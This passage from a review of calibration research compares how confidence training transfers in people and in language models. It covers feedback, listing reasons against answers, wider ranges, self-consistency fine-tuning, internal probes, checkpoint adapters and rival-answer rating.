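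In the trained group, the share of ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% to about 60% on general knowledge but was only 50% on petroleum engineering. The untrained group scored around 50% on all three tests, so the trained group did no better on the engineering questions. Some transfer may still have occurred, because the trained group started slightly lower than the untrained group and scored higher on engineering than on its first test. The sample was small, and the researchers moved two people who had failed a quiz on the report into the untrained group.

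Giving wider ranges is about the simplest lesson that calibration training can teach, and even this did not fully transfer. Babadimas and colleagues think people may not have realised that the lesson applied to their own field. They suggest reminding people to use it, which would show how much transfer is possible when people know the lesson applies. Many participants had previously taken a course that covered calibration, but they were no better calibrated at the start than the rest. By contrast, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained group practised much more intensively, and their lower confidence seems to have lasted for months.

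### Is self-monitoring a general ability?

Training in self-monitoring is more likely to transfer if the same ability is at work in different subjects. Bornstein and Zickafoose found some evidence for this, separate from their test of feedback, when they compared students' results on general knowledge and eyewitness memory in two experiments. Each student's mean confidence correlated between the two subjects at 0.33 and 0.49, while accuracy correlated at only 0.09 and 0.16. Much of what stays the same across subjects is therefore a person's general level of confidence, which is what a confidence shift changes.

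Discrimination was also correlated between the subject areas, at 0.16 and 0.24. A general habit of high or low confidence can't explain this, so there may be a common ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But correlations of this size account for only about 3% to 6% of the differences between people. Measurement error probably lowered the correlations, since each test had only about 50 questions.

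Even if such an ability exists, training may not improve it. In Martin and Mandel's two large experiments, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were better calibrated overall. But their scores did not predict how much their calibration changed during the experiment, and neither form of feedback improved calibration, even though people practised the same task throughout. Carpenter and colleagues (2019) proposed that adaptive training can improve people's ability to monitor themselves. Rouy, Filevich and Faivre (2022) discuss that proposal but still describe how to design such training as an open question.

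## How far calibration training transfers in language models

Researchers can test transfer more cleanly in models than in people. They can train identical copies of a model on different subjects, give each copy hundreds of new questions, and check whether its knowledge changed during training. A model's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones seems to transfer better than the match between its confidence and its accuracy. AUROC measures the first and ECE the second. Damani and colleagues trained their RLCR model with a Brier penalty, and its AUROC held up much better than its ECE on unfamiliar datasets.

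Besides handling new subjects, a model has to stay calibrated when users ask about its confidence in a different way, and when the developer's further training adds to its knowledge.

### Training targets from repeated answers

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on three sets of questions: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia). They had the model answer each question ten times, and recorded its most common answer and the share of the ten that matched it. They checked how often the most common answer was right at each level of agreement, and used that as the target confidence. On MMLU-Pro, for example, answers given eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time, so the model would learn to give them 35% confidence.

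The training examples used the model's own most common answers, right or wrong, so they taught it hardly any facts. Steyvers and colleagues also added random noise of up to 5 points to each confidence target. The noise made no clear difference to ECE or AUROC, but GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA with the noise and only 12 without it.

To get a more even spread of confidence levels, the researchers dropped many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, which left a much harder set. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 46% of all the GSM8K questions, but on only 23% of those kept for testing. This makes the gains larger than they would be on an ordinary mix of questions, because a model that claims about 95% confidence in everything is most overconfident on hard questions.

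### New subjects

After training on GSM8K alone, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on new GSM8K questions fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Training on all three sets at once worked about as well. Steyvers and colleagues then tested the models trained this way on three datasets they had not used in training, which cover medicine (MetaMedQA), law (LegalBench) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

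| Test questions | ECE, GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | ECE, Llama | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| Law (new) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
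| Misconceptions (new) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

In medicine and law, both models improved on both measures, though GPT-4.1-mini improved much less than it had on the training subjects. On TruthfulQA, ECE got worse for both models, almost certainly because they became underconfident. After training, Llama got 82% of these questions right and had an ECE of 0.18. Overconfidence alone could produce that ECE only if Llama had claimed close to 100% confidence in every answer, which is unlikely given its AUROC of 0.67. For GPT-4.1-mini, it would require an average confidence of about 96%, which is higher than its average before training, even though the training mostly taught it to lower its confidence.

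The difficulty of the questions explains this well. GPT-4.1-mini was trained on questions of which it got only about a third right, then tested on questions of which it got nearly 80% right. Similarly, Kelly and Mandel's course made intelligence analysts less confident in general, which helped on one task and hurt on another.

Training on a single subject gives an even clearer example of a confidence shift. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on school mathematics alone, its ECE on trivia fell from 0.41 to 0.10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.75 to 0.71. The model had become less confident without getting any better at telling which of its trivia answers were right. Training on MMLU-Pro alone did better, lowering ECE on trivia to 0.04 and raising AUROC to 0.78.

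Training on one subject can also make a model less accurate in another. After training on trivia alone, GPT-4.1-mini got 6% of the GSM8K math questions right, down from 21%.

### Why the ranking transfers better than the numbers

Steyvers and colleagues repeated the training of GPT-4.1-mini using agreement itself as the target confidence, instead of converting it into accuracy. If eight out of ten answers agreed, the target was 80%. This trains for faithful confidence, which matches the model's uncertainty whether or not it matches the model's accuracy.

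On the three training subjects, the conversion lowered ECE by 0.27 on average and left AUROC almost unchanged. On GSM8K, for example, it lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.04 and AUROC from 0.79 to 0.76.

Like a fitted correction curve, the conversion changes the numbers but keeps the questions in the same order, as long as accuracy rises with agreement. The model therefore learns to estimate, in one attempt, how consistent its answers would be, and also how much to discount that consistency. The two are separable, and only training the model on the second requires knowing the correct answers.

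How much to discount a model's raw agreement depends on the subject. Over the full question sets, GPT-4.1-mini's raw agreement had an ECE of 0.29 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.08 on TriviaQA, so it needed much less discounting on trivia. On an unfamiliar subject, a model can still detect that its answers would vary, but it cannot determine how much to discount their agreement. This would explain why AUROC rose on all three new subjects in both models while ECE got worse on one of them. But Steyvers and colleagues compared raw agreement across the training subjects only, so they did not test the explanation directly.

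### Reading confidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity might carry a more general signal of confidence than its words. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe reads the model's activity before the model answers and learns to predict the output of a second probe that reads the activity afterwards. With 500 training examples, the average ECE was 0.19 on questions like those in training and 0.27 on a different dataset from the same field, such as a second set of mathematics problems.

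Kale describes these predictors as transferring reliably within a field because they did better than probes trained directly on right-or-wrong labels, which had an ECE of 0.31. That is a low standard, because Kale chose the questions so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right, and always stating 50% confidence on such questions gives an ECE of at most 0.15. Between fields, such as from trivia to mathematics, the results varied with the model and the amount of training data, with no stable pattern.

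Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, had more success with a companion model, a small separate network that reads the main model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is right. They trained the companion on answers that the main model, Qwen3-8B, produced while learning mathematics by reinforcement learning. The companion did not influence the main model.

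On mathematics, the companion's ECE was about the same as that of an RLCR model trained on the same problems (0.096 against 0.105). On factual questions, which neither had trained on, the best companion's ECE was much lower than the RLCR model's (0.104 against 0.354).

The RLCR model failed because its confidence did not fall when its accuracy did. Its accuracy dropped from 54% on the mathematics tests to 31% on the factual ones, while its mean confidence went from 60% to 62%. On three sets of factual questions, one version of the companion gave mean confidences of 39%, 54% and 35%, and the main model answered 32%, 57% and 34% correctly. If the companion had given low confidence to anything unfamiliar, it would not have given higher confidence on the easiest set.

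The variety of the training answers seems to matter. Ni and colleagues also trained a companion on the same number of answers, all from the finished model. On the factual questions, its ECE was 0.176, and its AUROC was 0.667, compared with an AUROC of 0.726 for the best companion trained on answers from every stage. The model makes mistakes early in training that it later stops making, so a companion trained only on the finished model's answers has fewer kinds of failure to learn from.

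Companions work only for someone with access to the model's internals, and they do not change the confidence the model itself states to users.

Agents are harder to calibrate because they work in many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, condensed the token probabilities from all of an agent's steps into 48 numbers, such as how sharply confidence changed between steps and how low it was at the start. A simple formula turns these numbers into a probability that the agent has succeeded. After training on several pooled sets of tasks, this calibrator had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on GAIA, a set of difficult tool-using tasks that was not used in training.

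A low ECE could again reflect only a shift in the overall level of confidence. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their method on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for confidence taken from the agent's last step and corrected with a fitted temperature. But the AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.63 respectively, so the method's advantage on that test was almost entirely in the overall level of confidence.

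### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also used a task in which the model reads two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Psychologists use similar comparisons with people, because the result doesn't depend on how someone uses a scale.

GPT-4.1-mini was trained either to compare its confidence on two questions or to give numerical confidence, and neither kind of training helped with the other task. If the model drew on one inner sense of certainty for both, training on either should have helped with the other. Training on comparisons improved its comparisons, including on new subjects. But on the three new subjects, it changed the AUROC of the model's numerical confidence by −0.02 and the ECE by 0.00. After training on numerical confidence, the model picked the question with the more consistent answers slightly less often than before.

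Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines, but their results could have a more modest explanation, because the tasks also differ in timing. The model states a numerical confidence after giving its answer, but it chooses between two questions before answering either. Finlay and colleagues argued that confidence before and after reasoning may be two different estimates.

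Some of the gain from numerical training may also come from the model learning to express information it already has. Before any training, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.53. Yet when it compared a question it got right with one it got wrong, it picked the one it got right 75% of the time. The researchers used only pairs with different levels of agreement, which makes the comparisons easier, but the model clearly had information that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Training on numbers raised the AUROC to 0.76, about the level the comparisons had already reached. On the other two training subjects, stated confidence fell short of the comparisons by much less.

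Training on both tasks together worked better than training on either. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's numerical confidence on the new subjects.

| | ECE, medicine | ECE, law | ECE, misconceptions | AUROC, medicine | AUROC, law | AUROC, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained on comparisons | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
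| Trained on numbers | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Trained on both | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

GPT-4.1-mini also got better at comparing questions. On the new subjects, it picked the question with the more consistent answers 73% of the time after joint training and 67% after training on comparisons alone.

In Llama, joint training again improved numerical confidence, raising average AUROC on the new subjects by 0.03 and lowering ECE by 0.03. But Llama did worse at comparisons after joint training than after training on comparisons alone (66% against 69%). So adding training on one task can worsen performance on another, though two models are too few to say which result is typical. Joint training also uses more examples than training on one task, which may explain part of the benefit.

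### Later versions of the same model

Developers keep training their models, so a confidence signal calibrated for one version may not be calibrated for a later one. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's confidence can stay calibrated as its knowledge changes, without new labels marking answers right or wrong. They used Olmo 3 and Marin, open models with published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in pretraining. They trained early checkpoints to state their confidence using an adapter, a small set of added weights, then attached the adapter to later checkpoints and measured how well it worked.

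An ordinary test overstates how well a model's confidence tracks what that particular checkpoint knows, because successive checkpoints mostly know the same things. Models learn common facts early and retain them, but may never learn obscure ones. Wang and colleagues took an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and reused those scores for later checkpoints. The reused scores had an AUROC of at least 0.8 on every test, even though they were produced without any information from the later checkpoints.

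They therefore built contrast sets, which contain only questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. Suppose an early checkpoint names Sydney as the capital of Australia and a later one names Canberra. A method that relies only on the question's difficulty gives both answers the same confidence, so its AUROC over the whole contrast set is exactly 0.5. To score higher, a method has to assign more confidence to the checkpoint that answers correctly.

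Exactly one of the two answers to each contrast question is right, so even perfectly calibrated confidences need adjusting to allow for this. If the checkpoints' confidences are p₁ and p₂, the adjusted confidence in the first answer is:

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

The formula converts two confidences of 80% to 50% each, and confidences of 90% and 60% to 86% and 14%. It treats the two results as independent, which is not strictly true of checkpoints from the same model, but measures based only on which answer got the higher confidence showed the same pattern.

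The table gives AUROC on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The "oracle" is an adapter trained on the later checkpoints themselves, so its score shows roughly how much room for improvement there is.

| | Marin 8B, all | Marin 8B, contrast | Olmo 3 7B, all | Olmo 3 7B, contrast | Olmo 3 32B, all | Olmo 3 32B, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the later checkpoint is right | 0.549 | 0.735 | 0.540 | 0.633 | 0.549 | 0.653 |
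| Self-consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.873 | 0.741 | 0.893 | 0.754 |
| Trained on early checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.860 | 0.757 |
| Oracle | 0.890 | 0.825 | 0.888 | 0.855 | 0.894 | 0.840 |

Marin's self-consistency was practically as good as the oracle across all the questions, but on the contrast set it was well behind the oracle and only a little better than always betting on the later checkpoint. When Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to questions the model had learned and those it had forgotten, self-consistency favoured the right answer about 67% of the time and the oracle about 73%.

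Two confidence methods can also perform similarly on one checkpoint and very differently on another. An adapter trained on Olmo 3 7B after 10% of its pretraining had an AUROC of 0.87 on the finished checkpoint, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on that checkpoint. But the adapter trained on the finished checkpoint had an AUROC of only 0.67 on the early one. Wang and colleagues suggest that features present early in training tend to persist, while an adapter trained late may rely on features that did not exist earlier.

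They also trained an adapter on two checkpoints, with random labels for the later one. The adapter usually became nearly useless on the later checkpoint but got no worse on the earlier one. Good calibration on the current version therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on the next. Calibration does seem to transfer from earlier checkpoints to later ones, which is the useful direction, but only on similar questions. When Wang and colleagues moved from quiz questions to biomedical ones, even the oracle lost most of its advantage, and both kinds of training did about equally badly.

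Ni and colleagues' companion seemed to transfer well between stages of reinforcement learning. When trained on answers up to one stage and tested on another, it kept an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89. It also worked on models trained with other methods, although less consistently on later versions of the RLCR model, perhaps because RLCR changes more inside the model. But these tests used all the questions, so the companion could have scored well by recognising hard problems rather than by tracking the model's abilities.

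### Predicting correctness without self-knowledge

Kapoor and colleagues also found that one model can learn to predict another's mistakes. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues introduced generalized correctness models, which learn to predict whether the answers of many different models are right. These predictions were at least as well calibrated as the models' own confidence, which suggests that a model could pass an ordinary calibration test without any knowledge of itself.

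Wang and colleagues replied by running one of these outside checkers, built on Qwen3-8B, on their contrast sets. The checker was given only the question and the answer. It slightly beat the oracle for Olmo 3 7B on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.808 against 0.795. Question difficulty can't explain that result, so they attribute it to the checker's own ability to answer many of the questions. The checker fell well behind the oracle for Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, whose contrast questions Qwen3-8B more often gets wrong. A fixed checker will therefore become less useful as the model it checks improves.

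This is a good argument for self-knowledge in the most capable models, which have no stronger model to check them. It gives weaker support for using contrast sets to test self-knowledge. Contrast sets rule out methods that rely on difficulty, but a method can still do well on them by using knowledge of the answers, as the checker did with Olmo 3 7B.

Marin's results on *Jeopardy!* questions raise the same doubt. Wang and colleagues had an early checkpoint, after confidence training, rate the later checkpoints' answers. Its AUROC on the contrast set was 0.843, higher than the oracle's 0.825, although it had no access to the later checkpoints' knowledge. Even without training, the early checkpoint's ratings beat the later checkpoints' own self-consistency, 0.806 to 0.760. Wang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that checkpoints tend to make different mistakes, so one that can't answer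 a question may still rate the right answer as more plausible than another checkpoint's wrong one. Self-consistency beat the early checkpoint's ratings in the other five combinations of model and question set, but confidence training beat them in only three of all six.

### Varied practice in people and models

Models trained on several subjects also improve on new subjects, but by less, much as people did when Adams and Adams trained them on several tasks. The evidence from models is stronger in one respect. In GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC on the new subjects rose by 0.05 on average without any general gain in accuracy, and an overall shift in confidence cannot produce that rise.

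More varied practice usually also means more practice, so it is hard to tell which helps. Wang and colleagues separated the two in one comparison on Olmo 3 7B. They trained a separate adapter for each of the later checkpoints, using the answers from all of them, and compared these with a single adapter trained across the checkpoints on the same answers. On the trivia contrast set, the separate adapters had an AUROC of 0.757 and the shared one 0.795. Having to work in several versions of the model apparently led the shared adapter to rely more on signals common to those versions.

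Training on varied subjects does not prevent a general shift in confidence if the model's errors are all in the same direction. GPT-4.1-mini was initially extremely overconfident on all three of Steyvers and colleagues' training sets, so lowering its confidence would have helped on every one. That shift could account for much of the fall in ECE in law and medicine, where the model also started out overconfident. To discourage such a shift, training would need to include subjects on which the model starts out underconfident, as it would for people.

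## Asking for reasons against an answer

Most of the training so far has relied on comparing people's past confidence with their results, and they often learned little more than to be less confident. In another approach, which doesn't require results, people look for evidence against the answer they have just chosen. The theory is that they are overconfident because they mainly searched their memory for evidence in its favour. If so, the exercise should lower confidence most when the chosen answer has weak support, which would improve discrimination as well as reduce overconfidence.

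### Writing down reasons

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had 68 people answer ten two-choice questions in the usual way. One question asked whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Before answering ten more questions, people listed every reason they could think of for and against each option, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7.

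Listing reasons cut overconfidence from 9.1 points to 2.8 and the Brier score from 0.246 to 0.209. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's long training with calibration reports had a similar effect on questions of comparable difficulty. But accuracy rose by 4.0 points while confidence fell by 2.3, so most of the drop in overconfidence came from more correct answers. Neither the gain in accuracy nor the gain in discrimination (from 0.009 to 0.018) was statistically significant.

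In a second experiment, 200 people answered 30 questions normally. On the next 30, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and stated their confidence. One group wrote the best reason for their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote both.

| Reasons requested | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One for the answer | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
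| One against it | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration improved significantly only in the group that wrote a reason against its answer, and even that group's drop in overconfidence was not significant. Koriat and colleagues conclude that people already think of supporting reasons on their own, so asking for one changes nothing. The contrast with the third group is less convincing, because its calibration error fell by 0.006, as much as in the group that wrote a reason against its answer. But another 44 people who wrote a reason for each option before choosing did not improve.

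People found it hard to argue against their own answers. Eleven of the 66 people asked for opposing reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones, and the researchers left those eleven out of the main analysis. In the group that wrote one reason of each kind, the opposing reason was often just a qualification of the supporting one.

In the first experiment, people's confidence in their chosen answer correlated 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for it, but had almost no correlation with the strength of their first reason against it (−0.02) or for the other option (0.00). People who had written a strong objection to their answer were therefore about as confident in it as people who had written a weak one.

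Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections makes people less confident in general, which would be another confidence shift, but that people still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence.

### Judging each option separately

*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that other researchers have had difficulty replicating the first experiment. It proposes that people quickly settle on the more familiar option, build an explanation of why it is true, and hardly consider the other one. Asking for objections may not fix this and can backfire, because people who struggle to think of an objection may take the difficulty as a sign that they are right.

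Sieck and colleagues instead had people judge each option separately, as if it were a true-or-false question. The two ratings did not have to add up to 100%, and the researchers divided the chosen option's rating by the sum of the two. Someone who gives 90% to the chosen option and 60% to the other gets a confidence of 90/150, or 60%. If the second rating is 10%, confidence stays at 90%. The correction can also raise confidence, as when ratings of 60% and 10% give 86%.

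In an experiment with 184 students and 30 questions on personal finance, each question had either a plausible wrong option or an implausible one, which made the question easier. Separate ratings reduced both confidence and overconfidence, and made confidence more sensitive to how plausible the wrong option was. Among students who chose an answer first, the implausible option raised confidence by 0.67 standard deviations with separate ratings but by only 0.15 with the usual method. A uniform shift in confidence would not produce this difference. However, separate ratings did not significantly reduce the hard-easy effect.

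The gain in sensitivity was smaller in a second experiment with 141 students, and not statistically significant. Some of these students also had to explain why each option might be true before rating it. This lowered overconfidence further, but left them underconfident on some of the questions.

People can also consider what they don't know, instead of arguing for another answer. In *Known Unknowns* (2015), listing missing information reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative did. It lowered confidence only in areas where people had been overconfident, so it is one of the few exercises that seem to do more than raise or lower confidence overall.

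### Surprise and the prospect of a discussion

In *Two Methods of Reducing Overconfidence*, Arkes, Christensen and colleagues (1987) tried two ways of making people doubt their answers. One was to give them the practice questions described earlier, which looked easier than they were. People became slightly underconfident once they learned how badly they had done. Pulford and Colman explain that feedback lowered confidence most when it contradicted people's impression of their own performance, and less when they already knew they were doing badly.

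The other method was to tell people they would have to discuss their answers with their peers. People who were told this took longer to decide and were significantly less overconfident. They may have used the extra time to look for objections their peers might raise. But Pulford and Colman think they were concerned about how they would look, in which case they may have stated lower confidence without feeling any less sure.

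Expecting to have to justify a judgment could also cause underconfidence. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research in which intelligence analysts were most underconfident where they were likely to face the most pressure to justify their judgments.

### Premortems, equivalent bets and wider ranges

The course for intelligence analysts that Kelly and Mandel studied includes a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein. In a premortem, people assume the answer is wrong and explain why, whereas Koriat and colleagues' subjects only had to say why an answer might be wrong. Assuming the mistake may make it easier to think of reasons, though it gives people no new information.

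The course's other exercise, the equivalent-bet test, has people choose between betting on their answer and betting on a wheel. It addresses the separate problem of turning a feeling of confidence into a number. Both bets pay the same prize, so anyone who wants the prize should choose the bet they think is more likely to win, whatever their attitude to risk. The test can bring people's stated confidence into line with what they believe, but it can't reveal that the belief is mistaken.

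According to the course, most people who apply the test to their 90% ranges prefer the wheel but then don't widen their ranges enough, so it recommends starting with very wide ones. Because the course combines these exercises with feedback and warnings, the analysts' results can't show which part made them less confident.

Haran, whose doctoral research was on people giving ranges that are too narrow, calls this the most robust type of overconfidence and the one that responds least to debiasing. One simple remedy is to ask for the lower and upper limits separately. Hu and Simmons (2023) report that this slightly reduced overconfidence in a study by Soll and Klayman.

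Another method asks people to assign probabilities to a set of intervals that covers every possible value. To estimate a city's population, they might give one probability to less than a million, another to between one and two million, and so on, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The researcher then works out which range contains 90% of the probability. This makes people consider values they would otherwise have ignored. But if they tend to divide the probability evenly among whatever intervals they see, the range will be wider however well they know the answer.

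Widening people's ranges does not always improve their calibration. When Budescu and Du asked for ranges at several levels of confidence, people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right, and their 50% ranges were too wide. Widening all of them would have helped only the 90% ranges.

In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested whether people make a better single estimate if they construct a range first. Across three experiments with 550 people, some gave their best estimate before the range and others after. Kelly and Mandel cite this study as a reason to doubt methods that encourage people to consider alternatives to their best guess.

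Intelligence agencies advise their analysts to use a more elaborate method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they check each piece of evidence against several explanations. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that agencies adopted such methods without rigorous tests. Evidence on whether this method reduces bias towards a favoured explanation is mixed, and it may make analysts' judgments less consistent.

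### An exercise without a hint

Asking for reasons against an answer also suggests that the answer may be wrong. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) tried an exercise without that suggestion. People sorted questions into a fixed number of piles by how confident they were in their answers, then gave one probability for each pile. This made them compare their knowledge of different questions before thinking about numbers.

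Apart from a few small improvements, people did no better than with ordinary methods. Fischhoff and colleagues suspect that feedback and opposing reasons had worked because people learned from them which way to change their probabilities, without gaining a better sense of what they knew. The near-zero correlations between confidence and the strength of people's objections support this explanation.

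A hint alone may not be enough, though. Pulford and Colman describe an experiment in which Fischhoff and Slovic asked people to distinguish drawings by Asian children from those by European children. Warning them that the task might be impossible reduced overconfidence by only about 5%.

### Having a model list facts first

Researchers can prompt language models to do similar exercises. In Fact-and-Reflection, a model first lists facts relevant to the question, then reflects on them and gives an answer with its confidence level. Fang and colleagues compared this with asking only for an answer and a confidence level. The table gives averages over academic questions, trivia and school mathematics.

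| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% → 51.9% | 0.534 → 0.292 | 0.565 → 0.658 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.0% → 66.3% | 0.452 → 0.293 | 0.558 → 0.622 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.3% → 75.3% | 0.159 → 0.194 | 0.721 → 0.739 |
| o3-mini | 87.1% → 86.3% | 0.101 → 0.106 | 0.720 → 0.713 |

Llama and Gemma became better calibrated largely because their answers became more accurate. If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, the gain in accuracy explains about half of the fall in ECE for Llama and about 90% for Gemma. The other two models were no more accurate with the prompt, and their ECE got slightly worse. Step-by-step reasoning, the most useful part of the REHEARSE method, showed the same pattern.

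Fang and colleagues also asked each model whether its finished answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. This nearly halved Llama's ECE, to 0.277, but its AUROC was only 0.573. Llama's confidence was lower, but it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones much better than before. Listing facts improved Llama's AUROC, although this may be partly because the answers it rated were different.

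Neither Fact-and-Reflection nor step-by-step reasoning specifically prompts a model to give doubts about its answer. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model does write about what might be wrong with its answer, but these written doubts contributed much less to its calibration than the training reward did.

### Having a model rate rival answers

A model can also become more confident in a claim just because the claim appears in its prompt. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this suggestibility. For example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

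Their method resembles Sieck and colleagues' separate ratings. The model answers a question, generates several rival answers, and rates each one in a separate prompt. A small language model checks which rivals really contradict the answer and which are duplicates, and gives them less weight if they are redundant. Confidence in the original answer is then:

corrected confidence = rating of the answer / max(1, sum of the ratings)

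If the model gives 60% to both 1980 and 1990, the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.6/1.2, or 50%. If it also gave 60% to four more years, the corrected confidence would fall to 17%. If the only alternative to 1980 got 10%, the sum would be below 1 and the confidence would stay at 60%.

In a preliminary test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B rated its candidate answers, and the ratings added up to more on average when its own answer was wrong than when it was right. The total therefore gives some information about correctness, but it was close to zero for many wrong answers.

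Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared this method with prompting the model for several guesses at once, each with a probability. They tested the four smaller models on trivia questions, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC. The last column shows the average of the corrected confidence and the agreement between repeated answers.

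| | One answer rated | Several guesses at once | Rivals rated separately | Rivals and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.341, 0.604 | 0.171, 0.853 | 0.097, 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387, 0.720 | 0.538, 0.596 | 0.084, 0.806 | 0.177, 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189, 0.826 | 0.146, 0.678 | 0.168, 0.845 | 0.044, 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300, 0.702 | 0.254, 0.786 | 0.218, 0.791 | 0.121, 0.817 |
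| GPT-4.1 | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.338, 0.632 | 0.164, 0.729 | 0.089, 0.786 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.409, 0.617 | 0.535, 0.566 | 0.105, 0.662 | 0.088, 0.762 |

Rating rival answers separately improved both measures in all six models. AUROC rose by 0.06 on average, which lowering confidence uniformly could not achieve. The correction can change how answers rank by confidence because it lowers confidence most on questions where the model also rates other answers as believable.

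Asking for several guesses at once had mixed effects on ECE and worsened AUROC in five of the six models. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model given all the candidates together can use arithmetic to make its probabilities add up to 100%, which hides how believable each candidate is to the model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because this method uses the numbers a model writes, while the other methods use its token probabilities for "yes" and "no".

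This difference matters to ordinary users, who see only text. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had GPT-4.1 and Gemini state a number for each rival instead, ECE was 0.213 and 0.208, but AUROC was 0.607 and 0.595, slightly lower than with the token probabilities for a single answer. The text-only version therefore seems to improve the overall level of confidence but not discrimination.

Adding agreement between repeated answers improved AUROC further in every model. The combined method used five rivals and five repeated answers, which took about a third more computation than ten repeated answers. On trivia, agreement between 100 repeated answers from Qwen3-8B was still less well calibrated than the combined method.

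The method also works on longer texts. When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies, rating each claim alone gave an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.625, while the combined method gave 0.076 and 0.767. But agreement between repeated biographies already had an AUROC of 0.771, so here the rivals improved only the level of confidence, not how well it separated true claims from false ones.

### When confidence is already too low

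Dividing confidence by a number that is never less than 1 can't raise it, so rating rival answers separately can't correct underconfidence and may make it worse. Averaging the result with the agreement among the model's repeated answers can raise confidence again, but only if those answers are consistent enough.

Sieck and colleagues' version has no such limit, because one of their two options is always right. If a model answering an open question assigns 20% to its answer and 5% or less to each alternative, the right answer may be missing from the list, and scaling the 20% up would be a mistake.

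The check for duplicates also helps prevent underconfidence. Without it, "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" would count as rivals, and a model that was rightly sure of both would end up with about 50% confidence. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed the check, Qwen3-8B's ECE rose from 0.171 to 0.358 and its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.778. Both scores are worse than when the model rates its answer without any rivals.

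### Whether written reasons explain the answer

The reasons a model gives after answering may have played no part in producing the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave Qwen3-8B ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 questions. The model gave its highest rating to the answer it was most likely to generate on only 592 questions. So a model's judgment of an answer depends partly on something other than what led it to write that answer, and its explanation may reflect only the later judgment.

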